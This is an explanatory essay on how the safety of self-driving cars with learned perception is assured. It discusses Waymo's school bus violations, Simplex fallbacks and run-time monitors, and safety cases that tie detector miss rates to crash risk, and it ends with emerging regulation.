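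Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. This is meaningful evidence because the period includes roughly 20 school weeks, in which Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations at the 2025 rate. However, not every violation leads to a citation, and a district without cameras on its buses would miss many violations. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the original fix was adequate, and the NTSB's investigation, which began in January 2026, is still open.

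### Why the rule is hard to follow

The law is short, but a car has to work out from its sensors whether the law applies. A flashing light is dark in some camera frames, so the software has to combine several frames to tell that the light is on. The stop arm is on the left side of the bus, so a car approaching from the right, like the one in Atlanta, may not detect the arm until the car is already in front of the bus. Light patterns also vary. Waymo met with the Austin district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026).

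The signals can also change while a car is passing. NHTSA asked about cars passing a bus that is preparing to load, for instance one whose stop arm has started to move. A car already alongside at that moment cannot stop before it reaches the bus. Someone has to decide exactly when the duty to stop begins, and the car has to slow down early enough to obey.

After stopping, the car must keep track of why it is waiting, even if another vehicle blocks its view of the signals. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 after a similar case, a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view.

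Making the cars stop and wait whenever they are unsure would cause other problems. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked other traffic. The feature that caused the school bus defect was meant to keep cars from getting in the way. Engineers who change the priority of one rule therefore have to test the new version in many situations that don't involve school buses.

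### A good average record

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. The company told Bloomberg Government that its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians is one-twelfth that of human drivers (*Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* gives another company figure, 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury.

This kind of comparison sets the fleet's crashes per mile against the rate for human drivers. It is strong evidence about a whole system because it counts injuries from any cause, including bad advice from a remote assistant. Waymo's fleet had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, which is plenty for measuring injury crashes but provides much weaker evidence about deaths. The result depends on the human benchmark. Human crash rates differ between city streets and freeways, and people do not report every minor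 crash. Waymo also produces the comparison itself. But an imperfect benchmark seems unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference.

The same record contains almost no information about school buses. Suppose that the cars break the rule 1.5 times a week for a school year of 36 weeks, and that each violation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring a child. This would cause

$$1.5 \times 36 \times 0.001 \approx 0.05 \text{ injuries a year,}$$

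or one in about 19 years. At two million miles a week, the fleet would drive almost two billion miles in that time. An extra injury that rare would be invisible in the crash rate, so a fleet can have an excellent average while it breaks the same rule every week.

The violations matter even though nobody was hurt. Waymo's recall report accepts that passing a stopped bus may increase the risk of a collision, but adds that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working. This safeguard may have prevented injuries. The law also protects children whom the cars fail to detect, because a child who runs out from in front of the bus is safe if every car is standing still. If a car drives past, her safety depends on perception again, and the bus may hide her until the last moment.

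CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* also quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who says the cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week and perform in a way "superior to human drivers". People do break the rule often, and the Austin district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. By mid-January, about halfway through the school year, Waymo's 24 violations were roughly 0.7% of the number expected by then. Its cars had therefore done better than people only if they made up more than 0.7% of the traffic that met those buses. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each of its cars has encountered a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed to test the claim.

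Even if the claim is true, a fleet differs from a population of drivers. Many people committed the 7,000 human violations, and each can learn only from their own fine. The district reports fewer repeat offenders since it installed cameras. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a single fault can produce violations all over a city, and one team learns about all of them. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to Waymo answering a question about repeated violations with its average crash record, arguing that the company was choosing to keep exposing schoolchildren to a danger it could avoid.

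In Austin, Waymo kept operating while children were travelling to and from school, before its fix had been shown to work. It made the opposite choice on freeways. When its cars drove into closed construction zones there in 2026, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, and in November, after California barred its cars from freeways, it stopped freeway driving across the country. The district's request would have taken the cars off Austin's roads for about eight hours a day, and some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who injure more pedestrians if Waymo's crash figures are right. That is a serious argument against a full suspension, but a much weaker one against smaller restrictions, such as routing cars away from known bus stops when children are boarding.

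## A checked fallback around a learned driver

Waymo changed its planning software only after its cars had broken the school bus rule. Engineers can instead assume from the start that the learned software will sometimes be wrong, and add a fallback. A capable controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the machine, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when a run-time monitor predicts danger. This design is known as *Simplex*, and Crenshaw (2008) traces it to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

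*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a single fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up.

### When to switch

The fallback has to take over while it can still prevent an accident. In the terms of *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a state is *recoverable* if the fallback, starting there, can keep the machine safe from then on. Let $R$ be the set of recoverable states, and let $\tau$ be the time from one check until a fallback ordered at the next check would take effect. The monitor leaves the learned controller in charge only if

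$$\text{Reach}_\tau(x) \subseteq R$$

where $x$ is the current state and $\text{Reach}_\tau(x)$ contains every state the machine could enter within the time $\tau$, whatever the learned controller does. If the condition fails, the previous check guarantees that the machine will still be in $R$ when the fallback takes effect. The proof makes no assumptions about the learned controller, so that controller can be a network of any size.

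Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. Let $\tau$ be half a second, during which the learned controller might accelerate at 2 m/s². The monitor must then switch when the distance falls to

$$\underbrace{20 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.5^2}_{\text{before braking}} + \underbrace{\frac{21^2}{2 \times 5}}_{\text{braking}} = 10.25 + 44.1 \approx 54.4 \text{ metres.}$$

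This is the safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for a front car that is standing still. At 50 metres the car is still in $R$, but a monitor that waits for the next check may intervene too late. If the learned controller accelerates before then, the car will be less than 40 metres from the obstacle and need 44 metres to stop, so it will hit it at about 15 mph.

The time $\tau$ is also uncertain. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues point out in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that computing times on modern processors vary widely and are occasionally very long, which makes a true upper limit hard to find. If $\tau$ were one second, the car in the example would have to switch at 69 metres.

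For more complicated traffic, the monitor can compute the reachable states while the car drives. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a design that switches to the fallback if the car's reachable states over a short period overlap an obstacle or the reachable states of another vehicle.

### The monitor needs perception too

The switching condition depends on the distance to the obstacle, which the car has to get from perception. If the true distance is 50 metres and the network estimates 55, the monitor may not switch when it should, and the 15 mph collision can follow. If the network misses the obstacle entirely, the monitor never switches. The safety proof is still valid, but it assumes that perception is correct, which was the assumption in doubt. Uber's emergency logic in Tempe had this weakness because it relied on the same predicted paths as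 the planner.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes of cars under automated control, all with public investigation reports. In three, the software had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash barrier in the car's path. The fourth was the Tempe crash. The paper proposes giving the fallback its own, simpler perception system.

### A second detector with known limits

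The second detector uses lidar and contains no learned component. A lidar has a column of lasers pointing at different angles. On flat ground, neighbouring beams land at about the same height. When the line between two neighbouring points slopes upward by more than 10 degrees, the detector marks the upper point as part of an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues can use the known laser angles to calculate how tall an object must be to guarantee that the detector finds it at a given distance.

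The lidar detector does not classify objects, because a car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it. The detector may report obstacles as closer than they are, which only reduces performance, but it must not overestimate their distance by more than a certain amount. If it finds an obstacle that the network has missed, and the car could hit that obstacle within its stopping time, the car brakes.

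The car must also stay slow enough to stop within the range where detection is certain. If $D$ is that range minus a small margin, $a$ the braking and $L$ the delay, the car covers $vL$ metres before braking and $v^2/2a$ while braking. Setting the sum equal to $D$ gives the highest safe speed:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

In the team's simulation, $a$ is 7.5 m/s², $L$ is 0.01 seconds and the limit is 17.7 m/s, which implies that $D$ is only about 21 metres. The lidar has a range of 100 metres, but at distances longer than $D$ the back of a car can fall between its beams. The other rows below use the same formula and the paper's rule of thumb that haze cuts lidar range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100.

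| Conditions | Distance available | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 21 m | 17.7 m/s (40 mph) |
| Delay of 0.5 seconds | 21 m | 14.4 m/s (32 mph) |
| Haze | 10 m | 12.1 m/s (27 mph) |
| Dense fog | Under 1 m | No guarantee, since the beams no longer reach the ground |

The assumed delay is optimistic. The safety software's measured worst-case computing times add up to about 0.05 seconds, and a real car must also wait for the next lidar scan and for the brakes to respond.

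The team checked the detector on 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, drawn from 16 clear-weather scenes in Waymo's public dataset. An automatic comparison found 163 apparent misses. The team inspected each one and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the detector had split in two, leaving no real misses. This is a good result, but the same vehicles appear in many consecutive frames, so it is weaker evidence than 7,565 separate obstacles would provide. The team had also excluded 5,194 labelled objects that were too close for the main lidar.

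In simulation, the team deleted the obstacle from the network's output. Below 17.7 m/s, the car did as well as one that braked from the first moment. At higher speeds, it collided more often.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that the network misses and that are stationary or moving away from the car. Uber's software tracked Herzberg until the impact, so comparing the two detectors would probably have revealed no fault and triggered no braking. Bansal and colleagues accept a similar limit in their example of a deer that jumps into the road. Once the network detects the deer, the safety software does not intervene, even if the car then hits the animal, because swerving or braking might cause a worse crash and the software is too simple to assess that risk.

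### Allowing only actions that are safe in every likely state

A *shield* removes unsafe actions from the controller's choices at every step. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* builds one for a simulated robot that stands in for a taxiing aircraft:

1. Assume perfect perception. For each true state, allow an action only if the risk of leaving the taxiway or turning too far in the next few steps is at most $\lambda$, provided that the best actions follow.
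2. Use conformal prediction to make the network return a set of states instead of one. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the set contains the true state.
3. Allow only the actions that step 1 allows for every state in the set.

If the set contains "left of the line, pointing left" and "right of the line, pointing right", the first state may require a right turn and the second a left turn. No action is then safe in both, and the robot is *stuck*. Raising the probability in step 2 from 95% to 99.5% made the robot leave its limits less often, but the sets grew and it got stuck more often. The robot completed more journeys at 95% than with a shield that assumed perfect perception, but fewer at higher settings.

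The guarantee is also weak over many steps. For perfect perception, the paper proves that the risk over $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$, as long as the robot never gets stuck. The strictest setting tested, $\lambda = 0.1$, gives a bound of 96% over 30 steps. A bound of 1% would require $\lambda$ to be about 0.0003, which would probably leave the robot stuck more often. The paper leaves a corresponding proof for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the calibration images came from a robot choosing actions at random, whereas a shielded robot will end up in different places.

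### Forecasting a violation

*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes a run-time monitor that predicts whether the whole machine is about to break a safety rule. Many other monitors flag images that a network is likely to misread, but a misreading may be harmless. For a simulated aircraft on a runway, the rules are to stay within 5 metres of the centre line and 5 degrees of its direction. The monitor is a second network that receives the perception network's recent outputs, conditions such as cloud cover, and the aircraft's recent deviations. It forecasts a range of possible deviations for the next three seconds, roughly the minimum time a person needs to take over.

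The monitor can raise an alarm when the middle of this range breaks the limit, or only when an unlikely extreme does. The choice determines how many violations it catches and how many of its alarms are right. These are the results for the best of four forecasting networks:

| Part of the forecast used | Position: violations caught | Position: alarms correct | Heading: violations caught | Heading: alarms correct |
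|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 98.5% | 99.3% | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| 95th percentile | 99.7% | 96.7% | 81.5% | 51.5% |
| 99.5th percentile | Nearly 100% | 92.4% | 93.2% | 30.8% |

At the most cautious setting, about seven in ten heading alarms are false, and the monitor still misses 7% of violations. The position results look much better, partly because position violations were roughly twenty times as common in the test data. In many runs the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one, so the violation was already under way and easy to predict.

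This monitor also depends on perception. One of its inputs is the aircraft's true deviation, which Sharifi and colleagues propose to measure by satellite positioning. If that positioning is accurate enough for the monitor, the aircraft could steer by it instead of by learned perception.

Later work has looked more closely at the drawbacks of monitors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* evaluates a monitor by how much safety it adds, how much hazard remains and how much it reduces the system's availability. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) surrounds a car's perception with two monitors, one for its functions and one for anomalies.

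### Acting on the riskiest possibility

Perception correction keeps the original controller but changes the estimate it receives. Miao and colleagues reverse a perception contract to find all the true states that could have produced a given reading. The controller then acts on the riskiest of them. If a reading of 20 metres could mean any gap between 15 and 25 metres, the car behaves as if the gap were 15.

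In the scenarios that this correction made safe, journeys took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. But the safety proof requires the true state to be among the possibilities every time, and in tests it was there 91.2% of the time. How well the correction worked also depended on the steering controller. The team tested three controllers in the same 15 combinations of road and bad weather, and none was safe in any of them without correction. The correction made one controller safe in all 15, another in 12 and the third in 6.

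The method also assumes that any action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in the others. This holds for following distance, since braking hard enough for a 15-metre gap is also enough for a 25-metre gap. It can fail for steering, because a car at the left edge of its lane and one at the right edge are equally close to leaving it but must steer in opposite directions. If the system can't tell which edge the car is at, a shield would allow no action, while the correction would pick one edge and might steer the car over the other.

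### Networks with few internal boundaries

*End-to-end driving models*, which turn sensor data into a driving plan with one network, give engineers no separate distance estimate to correct, shield or bound with a contract. Some of these models produce intermediate outputs such as detected objects, but their parts are trained together, and nothing guarantees that the plan agrees with those outputs.

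According to *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), recent end-to-end methods lack an explicit run-time safety layer. The well-known model VAD penalises unsafe plans in training but does not enforce the same constraints while driving. The paper also describes models that steer straight for the next navigation point at a junction instead of following the road. Monitors that check only distances and speeds are not designed to catch misinterpreted directions, so the paper tests a Simplex switch that checks whether the car is heading the right way.

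Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose restoring a boundary between perception and the rest of the system. Perception would pass on an explicit description of the scene, with the uncertainty and period of validity of each item, and report "unknown" when its assumptions fail. Testers, verifiers and run-time monitors could all use this description. It may reduce performance, since an end-to-end network can use details that a fixed description leaves out. They would also run the learned controller inside a Simplex design.

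Developers who keep a single network can still check its plan from outside. A separate detector could look for obstacles along the planned path, and a fallback could brake if the detector found one. The safety argument would then depend almost entirely on the detector, the switching rule and the fallback.

### NVIDIA's paired system in a Mercedes-Benz

NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software, which debuted in the production Mercedes-Benz CLA, as an end-to-end model for the main driving task with a conventional safety system running alongside it. According to Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, the combination provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The conventional system is meant to keep the car within safe limits, including in rare situations missing from the model's training.

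Kani cites several outside assessments. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, gave the CLA the highest overall score of the 49 models it rated in 2025. The testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. NVIDIA's in-car operating system conforms to the strictest level of ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics.

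These checks are useful, but they provide little information about the switch between the two systems. Euro NCAP's score combines crash protection with features such as emergency braking, so it reflects the whole car's performance in set tests. Kani does not say when the conventional system overrides the model, at what range it is certain to detect an obstacle, or how often it intervenes unnecessarily. Without these details, an outsider cannot tell whether this is Simplex in the strict sense, with a proven set of recoverable states, or two good systems that usually catch each other's mistakes.

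In the CLA, the human driver provides another layer of safety. NVIDIA's *Mercedes Benz* page calls the system Level 2++, an industry label for advanced assistance that a person must still supervise. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes the same pairing of learned and conventional systems in the new S-Class, which is intended for future Level 4 robotaxis. More will depend on the conventional system there, because Level 4 robotaxis drive themselves within their operational design domain without a supervising driver.

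### The price of caution

A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will brake unnecessarily about every 17 minutes. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and engineers may weaken the safeguard to avoid it, as Uber did with its one-second delay.

Cautious assumptions in the proof also make the fallback take over from the learned driver earlier. If engineers can guarantee only 3 m/s² of braking in the earlier example, perhaps because the road might be wet, the fallback has to take over at 84 metres instead of 54. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this effect for mobile robots by working out the recoverable states for the current situation and choosing among several fallback controllers. They note that safety filters, which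 adjust each command instead of switching controllers, can make the commands oscillate rapidly.

The machine also has to be able to resume its task after the fallback takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the fallback then keeps control permanently. Their version returns control to the network when it is safe and retrains the network on the commands that caused the switch. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses the related problem of commands that are safe at the moment but make the journey impossible to complete. Its monitor looks ahead and rejects such commands early. In simulated highway driving with injected faults, this increased the share of journeys completed, but success also depended on a good recovery plan.

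Sometimes no safe action exists. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van four metres ahead, the car may never have been in a recoverable state, and the fallback can only make the impact less severe. A car could avoid this by passing every parked van slowly enough to stop in time, but that again trades usefulness for safety.

In other cases the fallback itself is dangerous. Stopping is a reasonable default on an empty street but not in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, a manoeuvre its designers had intended as the safe response to a collision.

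## The safety case: linking vehicle requirements to perception requirements

A safety case sets out the argument and evidence that a self-driving car's tests, monitors and fallbacks together make it safe enough. A regulator deciding whether the car may use public roads needs this argument as well as a list of those measures. Engineers usually arrange it as a tree. The claim at the top, for example that the car is acceptably safe in a certain city, depends on narrower claims, and the narrowest depend directly on evidence such as a test result.

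### Where the argument breaks off

*The missing link*, by researchers at the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker Denso, found in 2021 that published safety cases did not connect vehicle safety to the accuracy of learned components. Cases for whole vehicles state how much harm is acceptable, and cases for learned components state how accurate the component is. For example, a template by Bloomfield and colleagues includes sample claims that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how raising the 87% to 92% would affect the crash rate.

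Another team had turned "stop if a pedestrian is crossing" into "locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres", but had no general method for deriving the second requirement from the first. The Waterloo and Denso team proposed one. In their template, every step inside the tree of claims is a deduction, so if the lower claims are true, the upper ones must be true. Generalising from test data to the road is not a deduction, so it appears only at the bottom of the tree.

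### From a crash down to a single frame

The top claim is that perception errors cause a crash with probability at most $\gamma$ per frame of driving, assuming everything else in the car works as designed. The argument then goes down in seven steps:

1. Take the hazards from the vehicle's hazard analysis and keep those that a perception error could cause. Give each a share of $\gamma$, and keep back a share for hazards missing from the list.
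2. For each hazard, describe the driving scenario $H$ in which it can occur, such as waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic.
3. Use physics and simulation to find the pattern of errors $M$ that would make the car behave dangerously in that scenario. This is normally a sequence, such as missing the oncoming car for several frames.
4. Show that the scenario cannot end in a perception-caused crash without that pattern.
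5. Split the probability of a crash into three factors: how often the pattern leads to a crash, how often the pattern occurs in the scenario, and how often the scenario occurs.

$$P(\text{crash}, M, H) = P(\text{crash} \mid M, H)\; P(M \mid H)\; P(H)$$

6. Split the middle factor by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain or low sun, and write a formula that links the sequence to the error rate in single frames.
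7. Measure that error rate on test frames from the right scenario and condition. Count only errors that belong to the pattern, and add a margin for the limited number of frames.

Developers can start with a limit on the vehicle's crash risk and derive a maximum error rate for the network, or start with an existing network's error rate and derive an upper bound on the crash risk.

### A stopped car ahead

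The paper works through one hazard, in which the car fails to keep braking for a stopped vehicle. The learned component is PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar scans and processes ten scans a second. The operational design domain matches the conditions in KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight, and the speed limit is 40 km/h (25 mph).

At that speed, comfortable braking starts about 35 metres from the stopped vehicle and lasts 55 scans. In the worst case, the software loses the vehicle at 19.65 metres and accelerates, and after 0.48 seconds it can no longer stop in time. This takes five scans. With the nine misses it takes for the tracking software to lose the vehicle, this makes the minimum of 14 mentioned earlier. The team counted any 14 misses among the 55 as a crash, even though scattered misses would often be harmless. If each scan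 is missed independently with probability $p$, the probability of the pattern is at most

$$\sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l}\, p^l (1-p)^{55-l}.$$

The only special condition was crowding, defined as more than ten objects within 40 metres.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test scans | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with 99% margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
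| Chance of 14 or more misses | $1.15 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.06 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Largest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the risk | $1.12 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8.86 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The two contributions add up to about one crash in 10,000 approaches. The team assumed a stopped car at every junction and a junction every 500 metres, which gives a bound of $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ per scan.

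The car makes 36,000 scans an hour, so the bound allows a crash about every 126 hours, or every 5,000 kilometres. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety proposal, by comparison, allowed one dangerous perception error in a billion hours. The paper offers the calculation as a demonstration and sets no target. Some of its assumptions are cautious, so the true risk could be much lower. Still, a 5% miss rate, which may sound tolerable for a detector, is far too high to support a strong safety claim about the car.

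Crowded scenes account for 89% of the estimated risk, although the network missed a smaller share of vehicles in them than in other scenes. The team had only 67 crowded scans, with three misses, so it had to add a large margin for uncertainty. With 1,479 crowded scans and the same measured miss rate, the total risk estimate would fall to about a ninth of its current value. A developer should therefore collect more crowded scenes before changing the network, and could not have worked this out from an average accuracy figure.

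However, the margin is too small because the paper uses a normal approximation for the sampling error, which works badly with only three misses. An exact binomial calculation at the same confidence level gives a miss rate in crowded conditions of up to 15.4% instead of 11.0%. The total risk then rises about sixteenfold, to a crash about every 300 kilometres.

### Patterns missing from the list

The argument covers only the hazards and error patterns that someone has thought of. For the rest, the paper suggests starting from a US government catalogue of pre-crash situations that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and basing the reserve on the remaining 0.6%. This assumes, as the paper notes, that data on human drivers apply to automated ones. The assumption is doubtful, because one could hardly have predicted from records of human crashes that the Cruise robotaxi would misidentify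 the kind of collision it had been in.

The analysis can also omit patterns of perception error that lead to a known hazard. The case study, for example, leaves out errors in the stopped vehicle's estimated position or speed. In the Tempe crash, the dangerous pattern was a label that kept changing, which a count of missed detections would not have shown. STPA may help find such patterns.

Even the figure of 14 misses assumes that the tracker is already following the stopped vehicle. If a van ahead turns off and reveals a stationary car, the tracker has no earlier detections of that car to use, and about five misses could be enough.

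### From test scans to the road

The calculation treats misses as independent, although a detector may miss an unusual vehicle in every scan. If one stopped car in 10,000 had a shape or surface that the network never detects, those cars alone would cause a crash in one approach out of 10,000, as much as the entire calculated bound. They would raise the average miss rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and a test set of 1,546 scans would probably contain none of them. The paper proposes separate formulas for typical and unusual cars, but someone would then have to estimate how common the unusual ones are.

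Separating the conditions makes the argument easier to apply in a new place. If 20% of scenes in another city were crowded, a developer could put that figure into the formula and find that the risk was about four times higher, without new tests of the network. But this works only for listed conditions. The formula treats all others as "ordinary", including those that nobody recognised as a problem.

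*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) explains why such lists stay incomplete. Engineers can describe an operational design domain by weather, road type and kinds of road user, but they cannot specify every texture and colour that affects a camera. The domain also changes. When electric scooters appeared on the streets, many datasets did not include them, so detectors would generally have classed their riders as pedestrians. Sensors also age, which alters the data even if the street stays the same. Collecting more scenarios helps, but *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) points out that it is unclear how to establish that there are enough.

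### What retraining changes

Developers retrain perception networks often, so the template was designed to make updating the safety case less expensive than rebuilding it. The hazards, scenarios and test sets do not depend on the network. After retraining, a developer reruns the tests at the bottom of the safety case and recalculates the numbers above them.

The recalculated numbers can be unstable. If a new version missed six of the 67 crowded scans instead of three, the calculated risk for the stopped-car hazard would rise about 45-fold, yet the three extra misses could easily be chance. Reusing a test set also makes its results less reliable, because developers who choose among many versions will tend to pick one that happens to do well on those scans. Finally, developers need to recheck the independence assumption, since a retrained network may miss fewer vehicles overall but miss the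 same ones repeatedly.

Changes outside the network can matter more. If engineers shortened the tracker's memory from nine scans to four, nine misses would be enough to cause a crash instead of 14. The bound for ordinary scenes would be about 900 times higher, even with the same network and the same test results. Waymo's school bus defect likewise came from a change in one module that made another behave wrongly. The saving on paperwork therefore applies only when nothing except the network changes.

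Regulators are stricter. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a document on AI in vehicles that rules out incremental learning in the field for regulated safety systems. Retraining creates a new version of the system, which must be verified, validated and assessed again before a controlled release under the UN's regulation on software updates.

### How the rules divide the burden

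Five sets of rules and standards bear on learned perception, and they put the burden in different places.

| Document | Status | Demand on the whole machine | Demand on the learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | International standard since 2022 | Acceptable remaining risk, including from unknown scenarios, and monitoring in the field | Find the weaknesses that could lead to dangerous behaviour |
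| UL 4600 | First edition 2020, third edition 2023 | A safety case for the whole product, with independent assessment | Arguments about training data and machine learning, with no set accuracy |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 as a specification, a step short of a full standard | Relies on other standards for vehicle-level safety | Safety requirements for the AI, control of datasets and an assurance argument |
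| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft, open to objections until late January 2027 | Safety management, a safety case, and monitoring after release | No separate accuracy threshold |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Guidance issued in 2024, first rule proposal in November 2025 | The aircraft's existing safety assessment still applies | "Learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data, the training and how well the model generalises |

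ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Abrecht and colleagues describe its causal chain, in which a triggering condition, such as a new type of stop sign, exposes a weakness in the network. The network then gives a wrong output, and the car may fail to stop. If the network mistakes the sign for another one that also requires stopping, the error is harmless. The standard thus follows the same path from component error to vehicle hazard as the linking template, but it lets manufacturers decide how to quantify it. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to AI components, and UL 4600 requires the safety argument to cover the whole product, including its maintenance.

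EASA goes furthest in addressing the learned component itself, asking developers to define an operational design domain for it as well as for the aircraft. This suits aviation, where engineers already derive requirements for each item of software from the aircraft's safety assessment, but someone still has to show that a given perception error is tolerable in flight.

### The UN regulation

The UN rules will probably affect the most cars. The UN's vehicle forum approved them in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but the binding version is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect when that period ends unless more than a fifth of them object.

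Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is for a wider group, including the United States and China, and is a template that each country may turn into law. Both require manufacturers to show that the automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

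Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, quotes several requirements for the vehicle, including that its driving "shall not cause a collision". The draft also requires the system to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, but sets no numerical performance thresholds and prescribes no technology. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomes this neutrality because it gives developers uniform requirements.

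This neutrality leaves the perception team without a value for the top of the linking template. The manufacturer has to turn "competent and careful" into a value of $\gamma$ and persuade an authority to accept it. More detailed guidance was still in preparation in mid-2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, this guidance covers safety cases and the credibility of simulations, and a refined version was planned for submission in September.

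China has gone further towards fixed rules. Its mandatory standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and specifies how a car must stop itself when it cannot continue. In the United States, NHTSA sought comments on the UN draft, including its requirement for a valid safety case, in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), but American manufacturers still certify their own vehicles. In July the agency began collecting comments on possible guidance, on topics including safety cases and remote assistance, and it plans to keep the consultation open until July 2027.

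### Safety or paperwork

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, supports safety cases that manufacturers have to keep up to date, because software changes can make old claims false. It also warns that without independent review a safety case could become "a documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe. It considers comparison with a careful human driver insufficient without objective criteria. These are an advocacy group's views, not findings, but the second concern matters more under the UN rules, which rely less on pass/fail tests than older rules do.

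Sceptics can point to some published claims. *The missing link* quotes one from a 2021 framework by the self-driving company Aurora: "The systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design." A company could document this at length without learning when its car fails to detect a pedestrian.

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, and the best-known example supports both answers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because the people involved assumed that its long flying record meant it was safe. He also concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

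A safety case might have made someone at Uber write down the assumptions that labels would be stable and the operator attentive. Those assumptions might still have gone untested, which is why independent review is important. Reviewers also need claims they can check. In the stopped-car example, an outsider can recalculate the crowded-scene margin from the published counts and find that it is too small, but no calculation can refute a claim that a process is "appropriate".
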